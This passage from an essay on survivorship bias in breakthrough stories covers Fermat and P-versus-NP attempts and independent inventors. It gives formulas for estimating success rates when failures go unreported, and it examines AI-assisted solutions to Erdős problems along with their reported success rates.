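Offering money also changes who tries. Some senders cared more about the 100,000 marks than about finding a proof, so their record may understate the chances of an outsider who studied the problem for its own sake.

Failed attempts occasionally get a story. Time's *science eureka* is about Samuel Krieger, who billed himself as a mathematical wizard and entertained reporters with mental arithmetic. He announced a solution to Fermat's equation that had come to him in the bathroom, and cabled Göttingen to ask whether the prize was still available. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so his solution must have been wrong. Reporters already knew Krieger as a showman, which helps explain why his failure reached a magazine while thousands of others stayed on a shelf in Göttingen.

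### Woeginger's list of P versus NP proofs

The P versus NP question asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. Until September 2016 the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept *The P-versus-NP page*, a numbered list of papers that tried to settle the question. Of its 116 entries, 62 claim that the answer is yes and 50 that it is no, with one paper on both sides. At least 50 of the claims must therefore be wrong, whichever answer is right, and a reader can work this out without opening any of the papers. (One of the 62 was an April Fool's joke, as its author had to explain.)

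Woeginger noted that experts had checked and accepted only one of the papers on the page. In it, Mihalis Yannakakis did not settle the question but proved that one method could never work. Ted Swart of the University of Guelph had used that method in the 1980s to argue that the answer was yes. Swart's failed attempt led to a result that could save others from trying the same method.

The list is a poor guide to outsiders because it does not record the authors' training. Some worked at universities, one was a third-year undergraduate, and others are identified only by name. Calculating a success rate for outsiders would require defining "outsider" and looking up each author. The entries are also not independent attempts, because some people made several. In 1996 and again in 2007, Anatoly Plotnikov claimed to prove that the answer was yes, and in 2011 he claimed to prove that it was no. Frank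 Vega has also claimed proofs of both answers. The list therefore contains fewer people than papers, which matters when estimating a person's chance of success.

Woeginger relied on readers to send him links, so his list includes only attempts that someone noticed in print or online. It leaves out proofs that stayed in notebooks or private emails to professors, and everything after he stopped. For example, Norbert Blum, a researcher in Bonn, claimed in 2017 to have proved that P does not equal NP. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* quotes a report of the doubts that followed. These gaps make the attempt count too low.

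Outsiders' success rate could also look lower than it is. Many experts refuse to read such papers, and Woeginger's page links to one expert's reasons. If nobody reads the work of unknown authors, a correct proof could go unrecognised. The computer scientists Lipton and Regan, who have spent a good deal of time reading such attempts, argue in *in praise of pnp proofs* (2014) that the attempts deserve a look. With a million dollars at stake, someone would probably read a correct proof eventually, so this error is likely to be much smaller than the one from uncounted failures.

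### Independent inventors

Astebro studied a different kind of outsider, independent inventors, who develop their own ideas instead of an employer's and may or may not have training in the relevant trade. His sample is still unusually useful because it includes inventions that failed and gives a value for those that succeeded.

Of the 1,091 inventions, 75 reached the market. *The Return to Independent Invention* reports the yearly return on the money invested in each, which was negative for 60% of them. The inventors of the other 30 or so, fewer than 3% of the whole sample, did not lose money. Six inventions had yearly returns above 1,400%. An inventor picked at random from the sample had roughly a 1 in 180 chance of being behind one of these six, the ones most likely to appear in a magazine.

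Yet a person who had invested in all 1,091 inventions would have earned 11.4% a year, more than on safe assets but less than on risky securities or early-stage venture capital over the long run. Much of that return came from the six big winners. Denrell described the same pattern among firms, but here the failures are on record, so the average can be calculated. An investor with money in a thousand inventions can rely on that average, but an inventor usually has only one and should expect the typical result, which is to lose the money.

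Astebro also found that some classes of invention did significantly better than the rest, and that an observer could have identified those classes in advance. The overall rate is therefore only a starting point for judging a particular idea.

Researchers can only sample inventions that have reached a certain stage of development. Ideas that people abandoned early on are missing, so the true share that reached the market is probably below 7%. However, a device can work and still find no buyers, which biases the rate downward as a measure of how often independent inventors find working solutions.

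### Estimating the count when nobody kept a record

Most of these stories have no archive of failed attempts. A reader can still estimate how many attempts were made by finding a comparable class of attempts, setting lower and upper bounds, and asking how many people could easily have tried.

A comparable class consists of attempts at the same kind of problem that take similar resources, by people with similar preparation. A story about a famous puzzle that needs only pencil and paper should be compared with the Göttingen letters, and a story about a gadget with the 1,091 inventions. Technical problems with a posted reward can be compared with contest entries on the platform InnoCentive, and counts of AI attempts are now available for some open questions in mathematics.

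This choice leaves room for cheating, because anyone who wants a high success rate can throw out the failures as unserious. Schlichting's account of his correspondents makes that tempting. Some narrowing is fair, since a physicist with a year to spare should not judge her chances by people who knew only school algebra. But the rule for who counts as serious has to use facts knowable before the outcome, such as a person's training, what they had read or how long they worked, or else it will exclude people because they failed.

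The number of attempts that left a trace in prize archives, patents, preprints or the memories of people who answered letters about them is a lower bound on the total. If the question is how many people tried, each person counts once. The upper bound is the number of people who had heard of the problem and had the means to try it, multiplied by a guess at the share who did.

The lower and upper bounds on the number of attempts can be far apart, as they are for Fermat's Last Theorem. The lower bound is about 3,800 attempts by 1997. If amateurs wrote up their failures as often as the social scientists in the TESS study, about 35% of the time, the real number would be closer to 11,000. If ten million people met the theorem in the 90 years to 1997 with enough algebra to try it, and one in a hundred spent more than an evening on it, the upper bound would be 100,000. Both the ten million and the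 one in a hundred are guesses.

Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. If one of the amateurs had found a proof, the success rate would have been between 1 in 3,800 and 1 in 100,000, and neither rate would justify giving up a job to try. Refining the estimate is worthwhile only if the two bounds would lead to different decisions.

When a story comes with no other information, what matters most is how many people could easily have tried the same thing. Dantzig's homework problems took him a few days of spare time. Any statistics student could have made a similar attempt at a similar problem, and one who failed would have handed in nothing and might never have learned that the problem was open, so even that student could not have reported the failure. Harrison's third sea clock took him seventeen years, and the Board of Longitude paid for his experiments. Few people could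 make an attempt on that scale, and those who did left behind minutes, accounts and hardware. Because easy attempts are more numerous and harder to trace, a success at something anyone could have tried in an evening is weaker evidence for the solver's method than a success that took years and other people's money.

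## Calculating a success rate from a set of stories

A reader who can estimate how many people tried can calculate a success rate from a set of stories. If only successes are visible, the comparison formula below compares how often outsiders and insiders succeed. If some failures are also visible, the missing-failures formula estimates the success rate of a single group.

### Comparing outsiders with insiders

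Suppose that N people attempt a certain kind of problem and that each has a probability p of solving it. They will produce about N × p solutions between them, and writers will turn some of these into stories. If r is the reporting rate for successes, in this case the chance that a solution becomes a story, then

stories = N × p × r

and so

p = stories ÷ (N × r)

Working this out for outsiders and for insiders, then dividing one result by the other, gives the comparison formula:

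p_out ÷ p_in = (stories_out ÷ stories_in) × (N_in ÷ N_out) × (r_in ÷ r_out)

A collection of stories gives only the ratio of stories. Anyone who concludes from it that outsiders do better is assuming, usually without noticing, that the other two ratios multiply to about 1.

The next table shows how wrong that can be. Outsiders in the table have a much higher reporting rate, because an amateur who solves a hard problem makes the news, while a professional who solves one in their own field usually just publishes a journal paper.

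| | Attempt count | Success rate | Successes | Reporting rate | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Insiders | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

Outsiders supply 8 of the 11 stories, or 73%, yet insiders' success rate is 30 times as high. The formula multiplies the ratio of outsider to insider stories by the ratio of insiders to outsiders who tried, then by the ratio of insiders' to outsiders' chances of having a breakthrough retold, giving 8/3 × 1/10 × 1/8 = 1/30. Selective retelling accounts for much of the distortion, since outsiders made only 10 of the 40 actual breakthroughs, or 25%.

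A reader can sometimes tell which group does better without estimating the reporting rates. With the attempt counts alone, the formula gives 8/3 × 1/10, or about 0.27. For outsiders to match insiders, writers would have to be almost four times as likely to tell an insider's success as an outsider's, which few readers of popular science would believe.

### Correcting for missing failures

Some records include failures, but fewer of them than of successes. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A success rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If s is the reporting rate for successes and f the reporting rate for failures, then

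visible successes = N × p × s

visible failures = N × (1 − p) × f

Dividing the first line by the second cancels N, which means that this correction needs no attempt count:

visible odds = true odds × (s ÷ f)

true odds = visible odds × (f ÷ s)

To turn odds back into a rate, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose that 10,000 people make an attempt and 1% succeed. If the public hears about 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, it hears of 90 successes and 99 failures. Even someone who looks for failures and counts all 99 would calculate a success rate of 90 out of 189, or about 48%, when the true rate is 1%.

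Dividing each visible count by its reporting rate gives the same answer, since 90 ÷ 0.9 is 100 and 99 ÷ 0.01 is 9,900. Medical researchers correct their data the same way. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* re-examines a trial of screening for osteoarthritis in which 159 patients in the screened group had severe pain after six months. Only 12.3% of the eligible patients in that group had joined the trial and stayed in it, so the corrected estimate is 159 ÷ 0.123, or about 1,293 patients with severe pain.

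The distortion depends on the ratio of s to f, which is 90 in this example. It can be much smaller. For the social scientists in the TESS archive it was about 3, so a set of experiments that worked half the time would appear to work 75% of the time. A ratio of 90 is more plausible for people working alone, whose failures leave no file. A true rate of about 1% is realistic for some hard problems too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of AI attempts on open mathematical questions found success rates of one to two percent at a time when people rarely published the failures. (Newer models do better.)

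Researchers who study rare outcomes sometimes leave out most of the failures on purpose. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to collect many successes and a small random sample of failures, then correct for the difference in sampling rates. This works because the researchers chose what fraction of the failures to include. Someone investigating a contest with 9,900 losing entries could therefore read 99 of them, picked at random, and lose little accuracy. A set of 99 failures that happened to reach the public would be harder to use, because nobody would know what fraction they were or how they differed from the rest.

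### When the bias cancels out

Comparing outsiders with insiders using records of this kind involves four reporting rates, one for successes and one for failures in each group. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for this. They calculate an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's, and then correct it:

true odds ratio = visible odds ratio ÷ [(s_out × f_in) ÷ (s_in × f_out)]

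If both groups report the same share of their successes and the same share of their failures, the divisor is 1 and the visible odds ratio equals the true one, however many failures are missing. Suppose outsiders succeed 1% of the time and insiders 10%, and both groups report 90% of successes and 1% of failures. The visible success rates are 48% and 91%, so insiders look less than twice as likely to succeed. But the insiders' odds of success are 11 times the outsiders' in both the visible records and reality. Comparing odds is therefore safer than comparing percentages.

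In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to 240 people with chronic lung disease who went to hospital with COVID-19 in England in 2020. They wanted to know whether users of one type of inhaler were more likely to die than users of another. Official records listed the deaths outside hospital, but nobody had counted the severely ill people who stayed at home and recovered. Among the hospital patients, the odds ratio for death was 1.07, which is almost no difference.

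The researchers then tried four assumptions about the people who had stayed at home. If the odds of death at home were the same as in hospital, the ratio stayed at 1.07. Doubling the odds at home for both groups raised it only to 1.08. Doubling them for only one group raised it to 1.28, and halving them for that group lowered it to 0.81.

An error that affects only one group can reverse a comparison of outsiders' and insiders' success rates, while an error that affects both equally does little harm. Outsiders' successes are probably more likely than insiders' to become stories, and their failures may be less likely to leave a record. Both differences would make outsiders look more successful, relative to insiders, than they are.

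*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* gives a real example in which the bias was small. The odds ratio linking smoking with having had a certain bowel examination was 0.69 among everyone in a survey and 0.76 among those who agreed to let researchers link their answers to their insurance records. Selection would have had to be very strong to reverse the result.

### How much the guesses matter

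The worked examples started from the true rates, but a real reader has only the stories and must guess the rest. The next table keeps the 8 outsider and 3 insider stories fixed and changes one guess at a time. Each entry in the last two columns is the ratio of the insiders' success rate to the outsiders', which was 30 with the original guesses.

| Guess | Original value | With a tenth of that value | With ten times that value |
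|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' attempt count | 10,000 | 3 | 300 |
| Insiders' attempt count | 1,000 | 300 | 3 |
| Outsiders' reporting rate | 0.8 | 3 | 38 (at the maximum of 1) |
| Insiders' reporting rate | 0.1 | 300 | 3 |

A tenfold error in any one estimate would not raise the outsiders' success rate above the insiders', but two such errors in the same direction could. If only 1,000 outsiders tried and 8% of their successes became stories, their success rate was 10%, more than three times the insiders' 3%.

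In the missing-failures example, the visible record is 90 successes and 99 failures. If people hear about 90% of successes and 1% of failures, the true success rate is 1%. If they hear about 10% of failures instead, it is 9.2%, and if they hear about 0.1%, it is 0.1%. Raising the share of successes they hear about from 90% to 100% lowers the calculated success rate only from 1% to 0.9%. Lowering that share to 9% would raise the success rate to 9.2%, but people are unlikely to miss nine out of ten solutions to famous problems.

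The guesses that matter most are the ones that could be wrong by the largest factor, usually the reporting rate for failures and the number of outsiders who tried. It is hard to tell whether one failure in a hundred becomes known or one in ten thousand. Refining a reporting rate already known to be above one half is not worthwhile, because the rate can at most double.

Errors in several guesses multiply, but they partly cancel if they are independent. Four guesses, each probably right to within a factor of 3, give a result that is probably right to within a factor of 9, which is 3 raised to the square root of 4. An error that large would not erase a thirtyfold advantage for insiders. If each guess is only good to within a factor of 10, the result is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the calculation can't show which group does better.

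### Small samples and repeated tries

Even if the guessed attempt counts and reporting rates are exactly right, luck still affects the result. If insiders had two stories instead of three, the formula would make them 20 times as successful as outsiders, and with four stories, 40 times. A standard 95% confidence interval for 8 stories out of 11 puts outsiders' underlying share between 39% and 94%, which, given those guesses, makes insiders anywhere from 5 to 125 times as successful. With a single story, the uncertainty is much greater. The expected number of stories could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold.

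The inhaler study has the same problem on a larger scale. Of its 240 patients, 92 died, and the confidence intervals for all four scenarios included 1, so the data were not enough to determine whether either inhaler was worse.

Even a record with no successes can be used to estimate a limit on the success rate. When nobody succeeds in N independent attempts, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ N. For the roughly 3,800 attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem sent to Göttingen by 1997, the limit would be about 1 in 1,270. But those attempts were all at one problem, and the same obstacle stopped nearly all of them, so they are only weak evidence about other theorems, even though they are strong evidence that amateurs could not prove that one.

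Repeated tries can also mislead when they succeed. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran an OpenAI model eight separate times on the same task, which was to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture said, roughly, that a finite set of numbers cannot have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. Seven of the eight proofs were correct, and in the eighth run the model pointed out the gap in its own argument. The 87.5% is a fair estimate, with a wide margin of error, of the model's chance of success on that task. But it is based on only one conjecture, which mathematicians had already settled when Huang chose it, so it doesn't measure how often the model can settle open conjectures.

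Statisticians handle the cases in between by calculating an effective sample size:

effective attempts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of tries, m is the number of tries at each problem, and ρ measures how similar the results of tries at the same problem are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten tries at each of ten problems give about as much information as 18 independent tries if ρ is 0.5, and only as much as 10, one for each problem, if ρ is 1.

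A success rate also depends on whether it is counted per try or per problem. A solver with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. If the story mentions only the try that worked, the solver will seem far more reliable than they are.

### What a single success proves

A single true story proves that the success rate is above zero, even if nobody counted the attempts. This is valuable when most people believe that something can't be done.

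A recent example comes from geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and most experts believed him for 80 years. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and discusses why people had missed it.

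One of them, Timothy Gowers, imagines giving an expert a series of hints for finding the proof. The first is to look for a counterexample. A choice between proving and disproving is a single bit of information, but Gowers thinks the hint was worth more because so few people expected the conjecture to be false. He had thought about the problem a little himself and had never thought of trying to disprove it. If an expert had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for instance, learning that it was false would be worth about 4.3 bits.

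Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the group, went further, saying that the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. She made this judgement after seeing the answer, and her colleague Will Sawin gives a reason to doubt it. The natural way to extend Erdős's arrangement is to build it from a different but fixed number system. Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's old result for every choice of system, so a mathematician who tried it would have seen no reason to continue. The successful construction instead uses a series of ever more complicated number systems.

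Thomas Bloom writes that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough advanced number theory to see that existing results would complete the argument. Knowing that a counterexample existed would have led them to try to disprove the conjecture, and would have encouraged them to spend time on it and perhaps to explore other number systems. It would not have given them the necessary number theory, which takes years to learn.

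Sometimes a success also shows how the solution works. Bloom and Sawin, with Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov, soon used number systems of the same kind to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. They write in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) that the OpenAI result inspired them to revisit the idea, and that their construction needed far less number theory. In Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom, who had already thought about the sum-product problem quite a bit, says that knowing something might be possible makes you "willing to try a bit harder".

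Huang's experiment comes close to separating the two kinds of information. Huang told the model that mathematicians had recently proved the theorem, but gave it no method and turned off web search. The model had been released before anyone published a proof. All seven successful proofs used number systems of growing complexity, as the human proof did, and two of them then differed from every published proof. Being told that a proof existed may therefore have been enough for this model. But Huang did not run the model without the hint, so the experiment can't show how much the hint contributed. Huang suggests replacing the hint with requests for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, at twice the cost. The prompts would then give no information about whether either was within reach.

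Believing a problem is hard can discourage people from trying to solve it, as Dantzig thought it would have discouraged him. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a later OpenAI proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks. The prompt told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that a problem's reputation for being hard can be self-fulfilling because it keeps people away. But the prompt also had up to 64 copies of the model work in parallel, so nobody can say how much the encouragement mattered.

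These cases prove that particular results are possible and show how particular solutions work, but they don't give a success rate. Daniel Litt, who also commented on the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

A success also doesn't prove that the solver's habits produced it. Other people can check a proof, or take a clock apart, and reuse what they find. Harrison's fourth timekeeper showed that sailors could find longitude with a watch and that a small, fast balance was a good way to build one for that purpose. Examining the watch can't show whether his lack of an apprenticeship helped him make it.

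### Is it reasonable to learn from successes alone?

The best defence of reading success stories is Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, an essay on learning from business history. It uses Rand Spiro's studies of doctors in the 1980s to explain how successful investors such as Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, who read a great deal of business history, avoid survivorship bias. Spiro found that in fields where every case is partly new, experts compare a new case with fragments of many old ones, as well as reasoning from general principles.

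On this view, a reader should collect cases without drawing lessons from them. A case shows at most that "this is something that can happen", and missing failures can't make that conclusion wrong. The essay adds that unusual cases are the most useful to read about. Doctors see ordinary patients every day and read case reports to learn about rare ones, and investors don't want average results. The essay concedes that survivorship bias becomes a problem again as soon as a reader wants a general explanation, and it recommends searching for cases that contradict that explanation.

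The central claim is correct. If a story is true, what it describes is possible, however many failures went untold, and a reader who knows more of the possible moves may well think of a better one.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. A doctor who reads about a rare kind of heart attack knows from daily work how common the ordinary kind is, and so has a denominator. Most people who read about outsiders have never met any of the thousands who wrote to Göttingen, so they know only the exceptional cases.

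People who see a set of success stories also find it hard to conclude only that such success is possible. Lifchits and colleagues tested this on 1,317 people, using five companies that had become worth over a billion dollars. Each company had one founder who had graduated from college and another who had dropped out. One group saw only the graduates' names, another saw only the dropouts', and a third saw no examples. Everyone then bet, for a chance to win a dollar, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build such a company. The analysis included only people who had correctly answered questions checking that they understood the examples were one-sided.

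Among participants who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. Most people in every group were at least fairly confident, and many volunteered a reason, such as that dropouts are more creative. The two groups that saw examples had learned from the same five companies and knew about the bias. The participants were online workers making a forced choice for a small sum, so trained investors might do better. Commoncog's essay offers anecdotes about such investors but does not test them.

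A set of successes can support a conclusion about rates under two conditions, which Lifchits and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Dropouts are more likely to succeed than graduates exactly when

share of dropouts among successes > share of dropouts among everyone who tried

Comparing two groups' success rates from stories requires a representative sample of successes and each group's share of everyone who tried. In the example with 11 stories, outsiders make up 73% of the stories but 91% of the people who tried, so even this distorted sample suggests that insiders succeed more often. Hand-picked examples are not a representative sample, and Lifchits and colleagues conclude that the only valid inference from them is that some successful people are dropouts.

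The second condition is also difficult to meet. One article reported that 57% of American students had not finished college after six years, but only 33% had dropped out entirely. The dropout rate was 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard. It is similarly hard to decide which outsiders count as having tried.

Commoncog's essay gives an example of reasoning from a case without overreaching. Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in 2025 with no promotional video, and it became very successful. The essay lists seven lessons that people might draw from this and accepts none of them. It concludes only that a launch without a video can work, so anyone deciding about their own launch needs some other justification. Solving a hard problem without reading the prior work can also work, but anyone who wants to try it likewise needs some other justification.

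## A case with its failures on record: AI attempts on Erdős problems

Readers of most breakthrough stories have to guess how many attempts failed. AI attempts on open mathematical problems are an exception, because several groups have worked through long lists and published how many problems they tried and how many they solved. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, whose questions Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. One of the solutions is also a familiar kind of outsider story.

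### Liam Price and problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model available to ChatGPT subscribers. He did not know that strong mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it over some 60 years. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he says he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes" on an idle Monday afternoon. A single prompt produced what looked like a proof. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such answers, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year Cambridge undergraduate who often worked with him. Barreto saw that it was unusual and alerted experts.

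Price counts as an outsider to mathematics, though accounts of his schooling differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that Price has no formal training in mathematics and has not attended university. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing.

### The usual opening and the new one

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but adding 10 would make it non-primitive, because 2 divides 10. A set's score is the sum of 1 ÷ (n × log n) over every number n in it, where log is the natural logarithm. The score of {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91, and the score of the set of all primes is about 1.64. In 2022, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman proved that no primitive set of numbers above 1 has a higher score than the primes.

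Problem 1196 is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Lichtman had proved that the limit is at most about 1.399 but could not lower that bound further.

In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the old and new approaches using chains. A chain is a sequence in which each number divides the one before, such as 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. Suppose chains are built at random so that the chance of a chain passing through n is at least n's score. A chain can pass through at most one member of a primitive set, so the chances for all the members add up to at most 1, and so do their scores. Solving the problem therefore comes down to finding a way to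 build chains that pass through each large number often enough.

Earlier researchers had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 60 to 12, then 4, 2 and 1. This rule tends to favour numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than usual, so the rates at which chains pass through numbers do not match the numbers' scores. The mismatch can inflate the limit by a factor of up to 1.78.

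The model's proof amounts to choosing the divisor at random. The chance of dividing n by a given power of the prime p is log p ÷ log n. For 60, the probabilities are 39% for 5, 27% for 3, and 17% each for 2 and 4. They add up to 1 because a number is the product of its prime factors. The largest prime is still the most likely choice but is no longer certain, which removes the mismatch and brings the limit down to 1. The weights come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes.

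Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected, and that there had been some kind of mental block. According to Castelvecchi, Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

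Lichtman called the model's raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to understand it. He and Tao shortened the proof, and Barreto used a company's software to translate it into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Tao, Lichtman, Price, Barreto and four others then wrote a paper that develops the method, settles three more open conjectures and gives shorter proofs of two known theorems, including Lichtman's. Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Here AI tools made the first two very fast, but digesting the proof still took experts' time.

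### What Price and the model knew

Price had not read the prior work on problem 1196, but OpenAI had trained the model on text that included published mathematics. That text very probably contained the usual opening. The model's new opening relied on a formula that Scientific American describes as well known in related parts of mathematics, although nobody had applied it to this kind of question. The model therefore resembles the physicist John Hopfield, who succeeded by importing a method into neuroscience, more than it resembles someone who starts from nothing.

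Price's ignorance may still have helped a little, because a person who knew that Lichtman had failed might have picked another problem. Barreto described a related effect in GPT-5.2, an earlier model, which made little progress when he and Price told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to prompt it so that it treated the problem as easier than it was, which Barreto called "gaslighting". This was their impression, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits George Dantzig's story about his homework.

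The case is therefore weak evidence that skipping the literature helps. It better supports Tao's explanation that a field's standard first step can mislead everyone who takes it. It also suggests that a solver can know a lot of prior work and still not take that step.

### Rediscoveries

Price and Barreto had been giving batches of open Erdős problems to AI models since December 2025. Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeat this until the answer seemed to hold. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem with no human help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made the same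 kind of mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

His proof was a rediscovery, a correct solution that was already known. Rediscoveries are common on such lists because "open" means only that nobody has told the list's keeper about a solution. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, and mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. The problem had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

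Whether a rediscovery counts as a success depends on the purpose. A person who solves a problem without knowing that Erdős had done so has shown an ability to solve such problems, but has added nothing to mathematics. A model's rediscovery is harder to interpret because the old solution may have been in its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call this "contamination" in *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe a spectrum, from reproducing a solution the model has seen to combining known techniques in ways that would count as research if a person did it. Problem 281 falls somewhere in between. GPT-5.2 Pro may have drawn on earlier proofs, but Tao judged its proof "rather different" from them, according to The Decoder.

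Researchers can test for rediscovery by using results that are too new to be in the training data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several tests of this kind. In one, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of a recent paper on a standard method for minimising a function in steps. That version proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1 ÷ L, where L measures how sharply the function can curve. In under 18 minutes, GPT-5 Pro proved that the property holds up to 1.5 ÷ L. The paper's second version had raised the limit to 1.75 ÷ L, the best possible, by a different argument.

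Bubeck also said that this was the first paper he had tried, so readers know the number of attempts. In another test, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked for the symmetries of an equation about black holes. He reported both the model's initial failure, when it wrongly answered that there were none, and its success, which came only after he had given it a simpler version of the equation.

### How many problems people tried

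Price's prompt was one of many that he and Barreto sent over about four months. The published accounts don't include the sizes of the batches or the number of failures, so nobody can work out the pair's success rate. Other groups did report totals.

| Date (2026) | Who tried, and with what | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind, with Gemini | 700 problems | 4 | 0.6% |
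| Early in the year | Many users, with various models | Not stated | Not stated | 1–2% |
| May | Google DeepMind, with a newer agent | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| August | Epoch AI, with GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| August | Epoch AI, with GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | 68 hard conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |
| October | OpenAI, with an internal model | About 4,000 problems | 372, some only in part | 9.3% |

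In January, Google DeepMind researchers ran a system based on the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten published solutions to nine others. Counting all 13 as AI solutions would raise the success rate from 0.6% to 1.9%. Finding the nine published solutions was still useful, since it showed that those problems weren't open.

In May, a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The 353 were statements in Lean, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom later examined the nine resolved statements, which came from seven problems. Four of those problems were clearly solved. Whether a fifth was solved depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two remain open because the agent settled only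 some parts of one and a variant of the other. Four out of 353 is 1.1%, but the true rate per problem is somewhat higher because there were fewer than 353 distinct problems.

The 1–2% success rate comes from a public database kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, and the successes are concentrated among the easier problems. Even at that rate, a hobbyist with no special skill who gives a model 100 different problems will probably solve at least one and have a success to report.

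Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most new AI results on his list had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from companies with better ones. But hobbyists may have tried far more problems, so their share of the successes doesn't show that they succeeded more often. Bloom also describes a flood of 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked but no human has read. Some may contain correct solutions, but most are probably failures that no database includes.

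### Tao's objection and lists fixed in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said that most evidence about AI's ability to do research mathematics has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". His first complaint was reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, that nobody can tell how much human experts steered the models, and that solutions may already exist in the literature.

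On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Outsiders had to guess the success rate because they had no published count of the problems Astra had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the rate 2%. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1–5%, and noted that an OpenAI researcher had mentioned failed attempts on other problems, including the Millennium Prize problems.

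Adamczewski and Bloom answered Tao's objection by choosing the problems first. Bloom picked the open Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult, and splitting some of them into parts gave 68 conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access but could consult an archive of older papers. A solution counted only if the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean and a separate program accepted the proof.

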